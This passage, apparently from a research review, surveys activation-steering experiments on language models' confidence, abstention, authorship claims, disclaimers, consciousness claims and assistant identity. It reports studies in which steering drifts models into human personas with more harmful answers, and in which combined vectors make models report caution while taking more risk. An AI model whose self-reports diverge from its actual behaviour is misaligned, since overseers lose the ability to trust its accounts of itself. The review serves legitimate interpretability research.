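To measure confidence, the researchers appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" to a proposal and averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each. The confidence direction is the difference in mean activation between 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals. For comparison, they also computed a commitment direction, which is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones. The next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar after 52 to 62% of earlier proposals, depending on the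 model, and after almost no final ones.

The researchers steered a single token with each direction and measured how this changed the model's stated confidence and the probability of a backtracking word. Each table cell gives the effect of negative steering first, then positive steering.

| Model | Direction | Chance of backtracking (points) | Stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
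| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although it came from answers to a question about confidence, not from examples of backtracking. The commitment direction hardly changed stated confidence. The positive effects on stated confidence were small partly because many proposals already scored close to 9, which left little room for an increase.

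Confidence may be an earlier signal that feeds into both the rating and the decision to stop, while the commitment direction mostly acts on the next word, which would explain the one-way transfer. When the researchers translated the directions into the words they favour, Olmo's confidence direction ran from "questionable" to "flawless", and its commitment direction ran from words like "However" and "But" to the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

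Two controls support this reading. A direction built from high and low probabilities of backtracking steered backtracking more strongly than the confidence direction did but had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction does not just detect the next word. Confidence also tends to rise during a solution, so the direction might have represented position in the text instead. Matching the high-confidence and low-confidence examples by position removed 83% of their difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

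However, the pushes were very large. At α = 1, the added vector was as long as a typical activation. Such pushes could damage the model's processing, but damage alone would not easily explain opposite effects. Similar pushes along the other two directions barely changed stated confidence, so they are a useful control for that measure. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues do not report results for a random direction, which would have been a helpful control for solution length and accuracy.

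It's also less clear that the models normally use this signal to decide when to stop. Without steering, Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64) showed a correlation between a proposal's position along the confidence direction and whether it was the final proposal, but R1-Distill did not (0.00).

### Shorter solutions at similar accuracy

In a more realistic test, the researchers steered every token the model wrote after an answer proposal, using lower strengths. The table shows the strengths they judged best for each model. The changes in length and number of proposals cover only proposals in the middle of a solution, while the change in accuracy also covers final proposals.

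| Model | α | Tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill 32B | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

On average, with positive steering the model used about 1,300 fewer tokens and made 4.2 fewer proposals. Negative steering added about 2,500 tokens without making the answers more accurate.

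These changes in accuracy are small partly because the steering strengths were chosen to keep accuracy steady. Doubling Qwen's negative strength to −0.5 cut its accuracy by 41 points and added almost 20,000 tokens to solutions steered from the middle. Many of those solutions probably reached the token limit, so the drop is weak evidence of how well a less confident model reasons.

With α = 0.1, Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when the researchers steered it from the first token, but only to 79.2% when they let it write 5,000 tokens first. They suggest that early steps affect all the later ones, so a model that is too confident at the start may fail to question an important step.

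That explanation is plausible, but the AIME result is weak evidence for it. The five-point change amounts to six of 120 solutions (four for each of 30 problems), and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Delaying the steering did not help in R1-Distill, where AIME accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering.

The averages over all five benchmarks are more reliable:

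| Model | Start of steering | Length | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | At once | −15.2% | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | After 5,000 tokens | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | At once | −8.4% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | After 5,000 tokens | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | At once | −20.0% | −1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | After 5,000 tokens | −10.4% | −0.7 |

Only Olmo's loss of 2.3 points has an interval that excludes zero (0.5 to 4.3 points), although R1-Distill also clearly lost 2 to 8 points on OMEGA-500. The delay reduced the losses but also cut the savings by roughly half or more. Part of its benefit comes from leaving short solutions unsteered, since most GSM8K solutions end well before 5,000 tokens.

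### When more checking helps

These results suggest that confidence affects when a model stops checking, and not how well it does the mathematics. Its effect on accuracy should then depend on whether more checking would help. Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, r the chance that further work repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Compared with stopping now, carrying on changes the expected accuracy by

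(1 − p)r − pb

which is positive only when p is below r/(r + b).

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues provide data for estimating r and b. They looked at wrong proposals on problems for which the model had also found the right answer, and at right proposals on problems for which it had also settled on a wrong one. Pooling their counts for the three models gives:

| | Lower confidence | No steering | Higher confidence |
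|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Raising confidence made the models less likely to change their answers, right or wrong, and lowering it made them more likely to. We would expect this if steering changes how much the models check their answers but not how well they check them. Based on the unsteered figures, continuing to reason is worthwhile when the current answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This threshold is rough because the differences are small and the figures come only from problems that the model answered inconsistently.

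An easy problem from GSM8K shows why lowering a model's confidence often doesn't improve its accuracy. Carrie has ten $20 notes and 140 quarters, and spends all the quarters and three fifths of the notes, which comes to $35 plus $120, or $155. R1-Distill had already calculated and checked this total, and without steering it stopped there. When steered toward lower confidence (α = −0.5), it gave the same answer, then wrote "Wait" and started again. If a model gets 98% of such problems right at this stage, even perfect checking could add only two percentage points. Steering Olmo toward higher confidence from the first token shortened its GSM8K solutions by about 22% and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 95.4% to 94.8%.

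One example of a hard problem comes from AIME 2026. Two sets of whole numbers are "cousins" if they share no numbers and can be paired off so that the numbers in each pair differ by 1. The task is to find the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. A chain of k numbers spaced two apart, such as 0, 2, 4, has k + 1 cousins. If a set consists of several chains far apart, its number of cousins is the product of the number for each chain.

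Suppose a model factors 4,040 as 40 × 101 and uses chains of 39 and 100 numbers, for a total of 139. The set works but isn't the smallest. Raising the model's confidence at this point could make it keep this wrong answer. With more checking, it might factor 40 as 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 and replace the chain of 39 with chains of 4, 1, 1 and 1, which brings the total down to the correct answer of 107.

The same push helps once the model reaches 107. In one of Olmo's actual solutions, the unsteered model proposed 107 and immediately raised the possibility of a smaller answer. With α = +0.5, it gave 107 as its answer and finished. So the same vector could harm or help on a single problem, depending on when the researcher applies it.

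Two other experiments support this account. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) measured confidence just before each "Wait" in 480 unsteered solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The expected gain from further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose and was small at high confidence, so a model that stopped at that point would lose little accuracy.

More reasoning can also do more harm than good. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that, as it kept reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model abandoned a correct answer on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. Steering with a difference-in-means vector reliably shortened this model's solutions, but steering by a constant amount does not identify the best moment to stop.

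### Deciding whether to answer at all

Confidence could matter more when a model can decline a question. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. The model answered with a single token, so there was no reasoning for steering to shorten.

They derived their confidence direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction should not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then steered the model on 500 other questions, with pushes of 1.5 to 6% of the activation's length. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28.2% of these questions. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it.

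Accuracy on the questions it did answer was 59.2% with lower confidence and 53.7% with higher confidence. From these figures we can work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| | Lower confidence | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Right | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 6.1 | 6.8 |
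| Score if each error costs 3 points | −21.3 | −79.4 |

Steering affects performance here, but whether it helps or hurts depends on how much errors matter. With higher confidence, the model answered more questions and got about half of the extra ones right. That is not much worse than its 59.2% accuracy on the questions it answered even with low confidence, so its confidence was only a modest guide to which questions it should decline.

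Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from declining towards the four answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because the shift in confidence is almost a restatement of the decision. The model always chose its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than any answer. The shift is the change in the gap between those same probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues also used this gap to select the questions for the steering vector, so the vector might represent a preference for answering over declining as much as confidence in a particular answer.

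Other parts of their work avoid this problem. They measured GPT-4o's confidence when it could not decline to answer, then gave it that option in a separate run. Confidence in the first run predicted which questions the model declined in the second far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. This is a correlation, but the option to decline could not have influenced the measured confidence.

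Stated confidence improved these predictions in all four models tested, even though it was a worse guide to whether an answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) followed this up with a steering experiment on Gemma 4. It found one direction for stated confidence and another for confidence based on answer probabilities, then removed the part they shared. Lowering stated confidence along what remained of its direction still made the model decline to answer more often. Raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely declined in the first place. Steering along what remained of the probability-based direction also changed how often the model declined, so more than one confidence signal seems to affect this decision.

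A model can use such signals badly. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer each question or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many correct answers as possible as a team. The models first saw how the teammate had done on similar questions. The study tested behaviour without steering, so it cannot establish what caused the models' decisions.

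Many models delegated more on questions they had previously got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for obvious signs of difficulty. The link was weak, with no correlation above about 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. A measure of uncertainty based on answer probabilities had a stronger correlation, nearly 0.5 in the best model. Some models relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

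Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. It gained 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had been right every time. Better access to their own confidence would not help these models much unless they also became more willing to act on it.

### Inserting a sentence instead of a vector

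A simpler way to change a model's apparent confidence is to write it into the reasoning. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, stopped a model just before it finished reasoning about a question and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. The two versions were identical up to the inserted sentence.

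They tested nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma4 and GLM-Z1 families on two sets of questions. The model could search the web in one set, and in the other it could ask for the most relevant of several passages it already had. Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 66.5. The difference was 53 to 70 points in two larger models accessed through online services, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

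To see whether these changes were useful, Saxena and Upadhyay first ran each model without a tool and recorded which questions it got right. A change counted as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong, or switched to answering without it on a question it had got right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%.

This figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which isn't 50%. Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 questions and would normally answer all of them by itself. If doubt makes it call the tool on 20 questions chosen at random, only about five of those calls, or 25%, will be on questions it would have failed. The researchers calculated a baseline of this kind for each combination, keeping the number and direction of the changes the same. The models beat it by a median of only 2 percentage points. Results ranged from 18.8 points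 better than chance for Qwen3-4B on the passage questions to 7.9 points worse for Gemma4-E2B.

In one example, a model had to say whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. It had worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959, but after the sentence expressing doubt, it still searched the web.

Poor targeting is partly a result of the method, which inserts the same sentence for every question. To respond well, the model would have to weigh the sentence against its own evidence and ignore it when that evidence was strong. A constant steering vector has the same limitation. Without any inserted sentence, most models called the tool slightly more often on questions they would have failed (a median of 5.6 points more), so they had some relevant information, but the changes caused by the inserted sentence barely reflected it.

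Stopping and restarting a model without adding a sentence changed its decisions very little, so the effect does not come from the interruption itself. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" also usually had little effect, but it unexpectedly cut tool calls by 31 points in Qwen3-32B on the web-search questions.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues compared text and steering at proposals where the model had been about to backtrack. Adding a confident sentence raised the share of solutions that ended within 128 tokens by 16 to 44 points, but a neutral restatement of the answer accounted for 6 to 24 of those points. Steering the last token of the proposal raised the share by 10 to 26 points. Steering also lowered the probability of a backtracking word immediately afterwards by 48 to 71 points, compared with 3 to 31 for the confident sentence.

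An inserted sentence has some advantages as a test. It works on models whose activations are not available, its literal meaning is known, and the model can evaluate and reject it. It also avoids pushing activations to unusual magnitudes. But it cannot show that the model has an internal confidence signal. A model without one might still call a tool after "I do not feel confident" is inserted, because in ordinary writing people who say this often then look something up.

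A vector can change the internal signal at many strengths without adding any words, and researchers can also remove the signal or separate it into parts. But as with any steering vector, the label may be wrong and the change may be unnaturally large. Steering over many tokens also changes what the model writes. Olmo's steered proposals sounded more certain, so some of the later effect may have come from the model reading its own confident text.

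Combining the two methods would help separate these explanations. Researchers could insert the sentence of doubt, check whether it lowers the activation's component along the confidence direction, and then restore that component to its earlier value. If the model stopped making the extra tool calls, the sentence would probably have caused them by lowering the model's internal confidence. If the extra calls continued, the model would more likely be responding to the words in some other way.

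## Steering identity, authorship and self-description

With a confidence vector, researchers can measure both how certain a model says it is and what it does next. Most experiments on identity measure only what the model says. They show that steering can make a model claim to have written a text it didn't write, deny having feelings or introduce itself by a human name, but few check whether the model still performs tasks as well as before.

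### Recognising its own writing

A model needs some information about itself to tell its own writing from someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, had the model summarise articles and continue passages, then showed it one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. The probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after a person's in 52 to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The base model, which had no chat training, performed at chance.

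The model's judgments about whether it had written a text hardly followed how predictable the text was to it, although its own texts were more predictable to it than human ones. In most comparisons, it would have done better by relying on predictability. When given two texts side by side, trimmed to the same length, it could tell its own from a person's but had great difficulty telling its own from another chat model's. "I wrote this" may therefore mean little more than "an AI assistant wrote this".

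To find a vector for authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery asked the model to choose between answers such as "me" and "someone else", labelled A and B, and balanced which letter meant which. They kept 290 pairs of texts, one human and one its own, for which the model got both answers right. They then subtracted the average activation for the human texts from the average for the model's own. They also removed the component along a "nuisance" direction, which they built from prompts that only told the model to output A or B, yes or no, or "I" or "he".

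Adding this vector around layers 14 to 16 of 32 could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any, regardless of who the author was. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the model answered "I think that I wrote this!" with the vector added, but suggested a journalist without steering.

A model that claims to have written every text is right exactly half the time on a test with equal numbers of its own texts and other texts. Steering this strong therefore removes the model's ability to recognise its own writing while making it sound sure of its authorship. Adding a fixed vector cannot do much better, because it shifts the activations by the same amount for every text. To improve recognition, researchers would need to enlarge the differences between the texts' activations, for example by doubling each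 activation's component along the vector.

Removing the vector is more informative than adding it. When Ackerman and Panickssery projected it out at the token where the model answers, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. The removal did not affect answers to unrelated questions or the base model, so the chat model seems to use the vector when it claims a text. But the claims fell whether or not the model had written the text, so the model became less likely to claim texts but not necessarily worse at recognising its own.

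The study's most direct test of recognition removed the vector from the text being judged but left the answer token unchanged. The model then gave the correct answer a lower probability in 53 to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if the removal had no effect. Three of the four results were statistically significant. The effect is small, and it was measured in probabilities, so few answers may have changed. Removing a random direction instead would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text in any way.

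Adding the vector to one of two texts had a clearer effect. It could make the model switch its choice to that text. The model could only answer "1" or "2", so a preference for words like "me" can't explain the switch. The vector changed how the model classified the text it was reading as well as how it answered.

### Introspective language and disclaimers

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) found a direction for self-reference using a single word, "glint". Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten texts in which it looked for "glints" in its own processing and ten about light glinting off a lake. Activations for the word had average cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.97 within the two sets, but only 0.53 between them. The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

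Dadfar added the steering vector to Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters while they wrote 1,000 numbered observations about what happens when they process the question "what are you?" Steering raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters by 0.59 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen steered run would score higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one about two times in three. Telling the model in the prompt that it was mere pattern-matching lowered the score by about twice as much.

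On unrelated requests, such as writing code or a recipe, the direction added almost no introspective words. It was therefore more selective than the SAE latents described earlier, which also inserted such words into answers to ordinary prompts. Dadfar counted words but did not check whether the code ran. The closest thing to a performance measure is whether the model followed the instruction to end with one word summing up its observations. Three of five runs ended with a coherent word at a strength of 2.5, near the setting used for the main runs, and two of five did at 3.0.

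Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and found that they depend on the chat template, the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Across eight models, answers to questions about the model itself contained a disclaimer 53% of the time with the template and 36% without it. Claims to feel or wonder rose from 1% to 15% when Maczan removed the template. The weights were the same in both cases, so the formatting alone changed how the models described themselves.

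Maczan then computed a difference in means between answers with and without disclaimers and steered three models with the template in place. The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 75% | 90% |

Steering with a random direction of the same length had no meaningful effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the real direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that drop is not evidence that the direction represents disclaimers. The rise when Maczan added the real direction is better evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the random direction's effect in Qwen. It could be due to chance, because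 the published rates are consistent with a sample of only 20 answers for each model and steering condition, in which case 25 points would be a difference of five answers.

A count of disclaimers can also mislead when steering is strong. At α = 3, 15% of answers were broken text. At α = 6, every answer was broken, so disclaimers disappeared whether Maczan added or subtracted the direction.

None of these three studies measured general performance. They show that steering changes what models say about authorship, inner processes and feelings, but not whether the same vectors make a model better or worse at mathematics, coding or recalling facts.

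### The consciousness vector

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, report accuracy figures for a vector that makes models say they are conscious. They took more than 2,400 short exchanges in which an assistant either affirmed or denied being conscious, and computed the vector as the difference in mean activations between the two kinds. They used it to steer Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models. The experiment provides evidence about what the models say, not about whether they are conscious.

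Asked to rate their own minds from 0 to 10, the unsteered models gave an average of 2.2, and the steered ones gave 7.0. Their other ratings changed too:

| Rated for having a mind | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Mountains, the ocean and the wind | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the vector restores a human tendency to see minds in other things, which safety training had suppressed. But the steered models rated televisions and mountains almost as highly as people. Belief in vampires also rose, from 0.8 to 2.1 on a scale where 2 means "probably does exist". The vector may therefore make models agree with unusual statements, or choose numbers around 7, without changing their views about minds.

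Their survey results do not settle this. Steering brought the models' answers on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom closer to those of Americans and made them more optimistic. But agreement counts as optimism in nine of the twelve items on hope, so a model that agreed with everything would also score as more optimistic.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a study of whether models can report concepts that researchers inject into their activations, provides a clear example of steering producing agreement. Without steering, the model always said no when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With steering, it said yes in as many as 12 to 16% of cases. Researchers therefore need to compare a steered model's "yes" about its own mind with its answers to questions like this one.

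Kim and colleagues also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want, on two benchmarks. MoToMQA has questions about characters' mental states and, for comparison, about plain facts in the same stories. HI-ToM has longer chains of events, in which characters move objects and tell each other where the objects are.

| Test | No steering | Change in points | 95% interval |
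|---|---|---|---|
| HI-ToM | 40.5% | −6.8 | −10.1 to −3.5 |
| MoToMQA, mental states | 78.6% | −4.3 | −11.4 to +2.8 |
| MoToMQA, facts | 87.6% | −0.5 | −4.8 to +3.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1% | −2.1 | −4.5 to +0.2 |

The fall on HI-ToM is about 41 answers out of 600 (200 questions for each of three models), far more than chance would explain. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the changes in belief came without any loss in theory of mind. The loss on MoToMQA could be chance, but the interval includes a fall of 11 points.

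The small change on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, is less reassuring than it looks because Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength to keep MMLU accuracy within four points of normal. They did not steer with a random vector of the same length, so it's unclear whether the loss on HI-ToM has anything to do with consciousness. Long chains of reasoning may just be easier to disrupt, as Raj's results on school maths problems suggested.

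Steering moved the models' ratings of themselves by about half the scale, but on every test their accuracy stayed the same or fell by a few points.

### Beliefs about a story

An earlier paper, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), did raise theory-of-mind scores by steering. It used short stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor believes the jug contains almond milk if she sees the swap, and oat milk if she doesn't.

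"Self" in the title means the view of a reader who knows the whole story. This view is the model's information about the milk, not about itself, so these are not self-representations in the sense used here. The experiment is still a useful example of how to test whether steering affects performance.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in Mistral-7B. The best probe for what the reader knows was about 98% accurate, and the best probe for what the character believes was about 78% accurate. They then trained probes to detect both at once and steered 16 heads towards the combination "true for the character, false for the reader". They did the same in DeepSeek-7B. The table shows accuracy on questions about what the character believes.

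| Model and steering | Character notices | Character doesn't notice | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, combined direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, combined direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions. Strengthening the character's belief alone did not help. Weakening the reader's view raised accuracy on the harder stories from 33% to 49%, which suggests that the model had been answering from its own knowledge of the story instead of the character's.

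DeepSeek's result is weaker. Steering raised its score by 27 points when the character missed the change and lowered it by 10 when the character noticed. But the model got both versions right barely more often than before steering, and slightly less often than with a random direction. Steering may mostly have made it more likely to answer that the character is mistaken.

Some of Mistral's improvement was also in how it formatted its answers. Steering corrected 33 answers on the harder stories, but in at least three of these, the unsteered model had already written out the right belief and labelled it with the wrong letter. For example, when asked about a cook who had not noticed that a cat had crushed his tomatoes, it wrote that he believed they were "ripe and perfect" but labelled this b) instead of a).

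Still, the controls are better than in most experiments on self-description. The direction also worked on a different set of stories, where accuracy on questions about mistaken beliefs rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 57.5% to 57.7%, and scores on three language tests rose by about a point or less. Ideally, a vector for a self-representation would also change performance on the relevant task, have more effect than a random direction and leave unrelated tasks alone.

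Later work suggests that such directions may be fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent the reader's view fairly stably, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, even when the change should not matter. A direction taken from one set of prompts may therefore represent something slightly different in another.

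### Holding the assistant identity in place

The most relevant study of the identity of the model as a whole is *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They recorded activations while three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answered questions either normally or in the role of characters such as a hermit or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average activation during normal answers minus the average across the roles.

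Steering away from the assistant end made the models lose their usual identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way of keeping the identity in place, which they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, then

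h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

With τ = 7, capping raises a component of 4 along the axis to 7 and leaves a component of 10 unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, it therefore acts only when the model drifts too far from the assistant. Capping was applied to eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss of performance on four benchmarks: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and 171 on emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some scores.

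This is better evidence about performance than most identity studies provide, but Lu and colleagues chose the setting partly by its results on these same benchmarks, so it would tend to look harmless. They also summed the percentage changes across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

Capping mostly keeps the model's activations where they already are. The threshold τ is close to the assistant's usual value, and a model is unlikely to drift far from that value on an ordinary maths problem. We therefore expect the score to stay about the same whether or not the model uses its identity to solve the problem.

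The result may not hold in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums calibrated on English do not transfer. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English minimum, capping would shift its activations on every ordinary request.

Steering the model away from its assistant identity would be a stronger test. For this kind of steering, Lu and colleagues report which identities the models adopted and how often they gave harmful answers, and note that strong steering degraded the text. We can't tell from those measures whether Qwen finds fewer bugs when it calls itself Alex Carter. To find out, researchers could steer at strengths that change the name but keep the text coherent, then give the model code to fix.

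### Why a changed self-report is not a changed performance

A steered model's claim to be an expert doesn't establish that its estimate of itself has changed, or that its work will change. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this kind of inference from self-report to behavior by applying the same vectors while models filled in questionnaires and while they made risky choices. In the two risk tasks, a model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further increases both the possible reward and the risk of losing it.

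The researchers built steering directions in nine ways, from four kinds of source, for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random directions. The table gives the typical effect in standard deviations from that average.

| Source of the direction | Risk taken in the tasks | Risk claimed in questionnaires |
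|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions and personality profiles made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. None of the 40 combinations of method, model and task passed the threshold for behaviour, while 31 of 40 passed it for questionnaires. Stronger steering did not change this. Directions derived from the models' own choices made them take more risks but did not make them describe themselves as risk-takers.

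The instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from a shortcut, since "Flip as many cards as possible" is also an instruction to prefer large numbers. When the researchers removed components for quantity, wording and answer format from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer passed the threshold.

The directions that moved behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore combine them. They took a behaviour direction B and a self-report direction S, both of length 1, and added

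(1 − β)B + sβS

after rescaling the sum to length 1. Here β sets the share of the self-report direction, and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The models could thus report more caution while taking more risk.

The two are not fully independent. Removing the directions from the models' activations throughout the network weakened the effects much more than removing them from the steering vector did, so later computation seems to share some components. Some of this weakening may have occurred because the removal disrupted the models' ability to give numerical answers at all.

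Suppose a vector raises a model's rating of its own algebra from 4 to 8 out of 10. If steering affects ability the way it affected risk, the vector may have changed only the part of the computation that produces ratings. The model's algebra could stay the same, or get worse if the vector also disturbs its reasoning. This is a concern because Li and colleagues built their ability vector from contrasting descriptions of the model, and in the risk experiments, vectors built from descriptions changed questionnaire answers but not choices.

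A direction built from the model's own successes and failures might be more likely to affect its performance, but it might not work on other kinds of task. Directions built from choices in one of two risk tasks kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they did not capture a general willingness to take risks. Similarly, a direction built from solved and unsolved algebra problems might reflect features of those problems and have no effect on geometry.

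There is even less reason to assume that a model's self-description affects its accuracy than that it affects its risk-taking. A model can take more risk just by choosing a larger number, but any effect on accuracy would have to be indirect, because a model cannot get more answers right by choosing to.

Self-report and behaviour can also change together. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues measured both stated confidence and backtracking, and found that their confidence direction changed both. An unchanged self-report is no more reliable as evidence about behaviour than a changed one, since the directions with the largest effects on risk-taking hardly changed the questionnaire answers. A vector could similarly improve a model's mathematics without changing how the model describes its ability.

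## Comparisons of small and large models, and explanations of resistance

Most of the steering experiments on self-representations used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading models are probably much larger. If researchers steer a very large model's estimate of its own ability and its score stays the same, the model may not use the estimate. Its later layers may instead have weakened the change before it could affect the answer, which is steering resistance. The change could also have been too small or in the wrong direction, so we can't tell from a weak effect alone which explanation is right.

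### Evidence that steering weakens with size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered one behaviour in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each model they computed a difference in means, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much it changed the probability of the target answer to two-option questions. The largest change was smaller in the larger models, and they fitted this curve to it:

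y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the effect at the best layer. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between the 7B and 13B models.

The curve has three adjustable constants and only three data points, so it would fit closely almost regardless of the true relationship. It also predicts a change of 1.66 for a 1B model, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The result is better read as a difference between three models from one family than as a scaling law.

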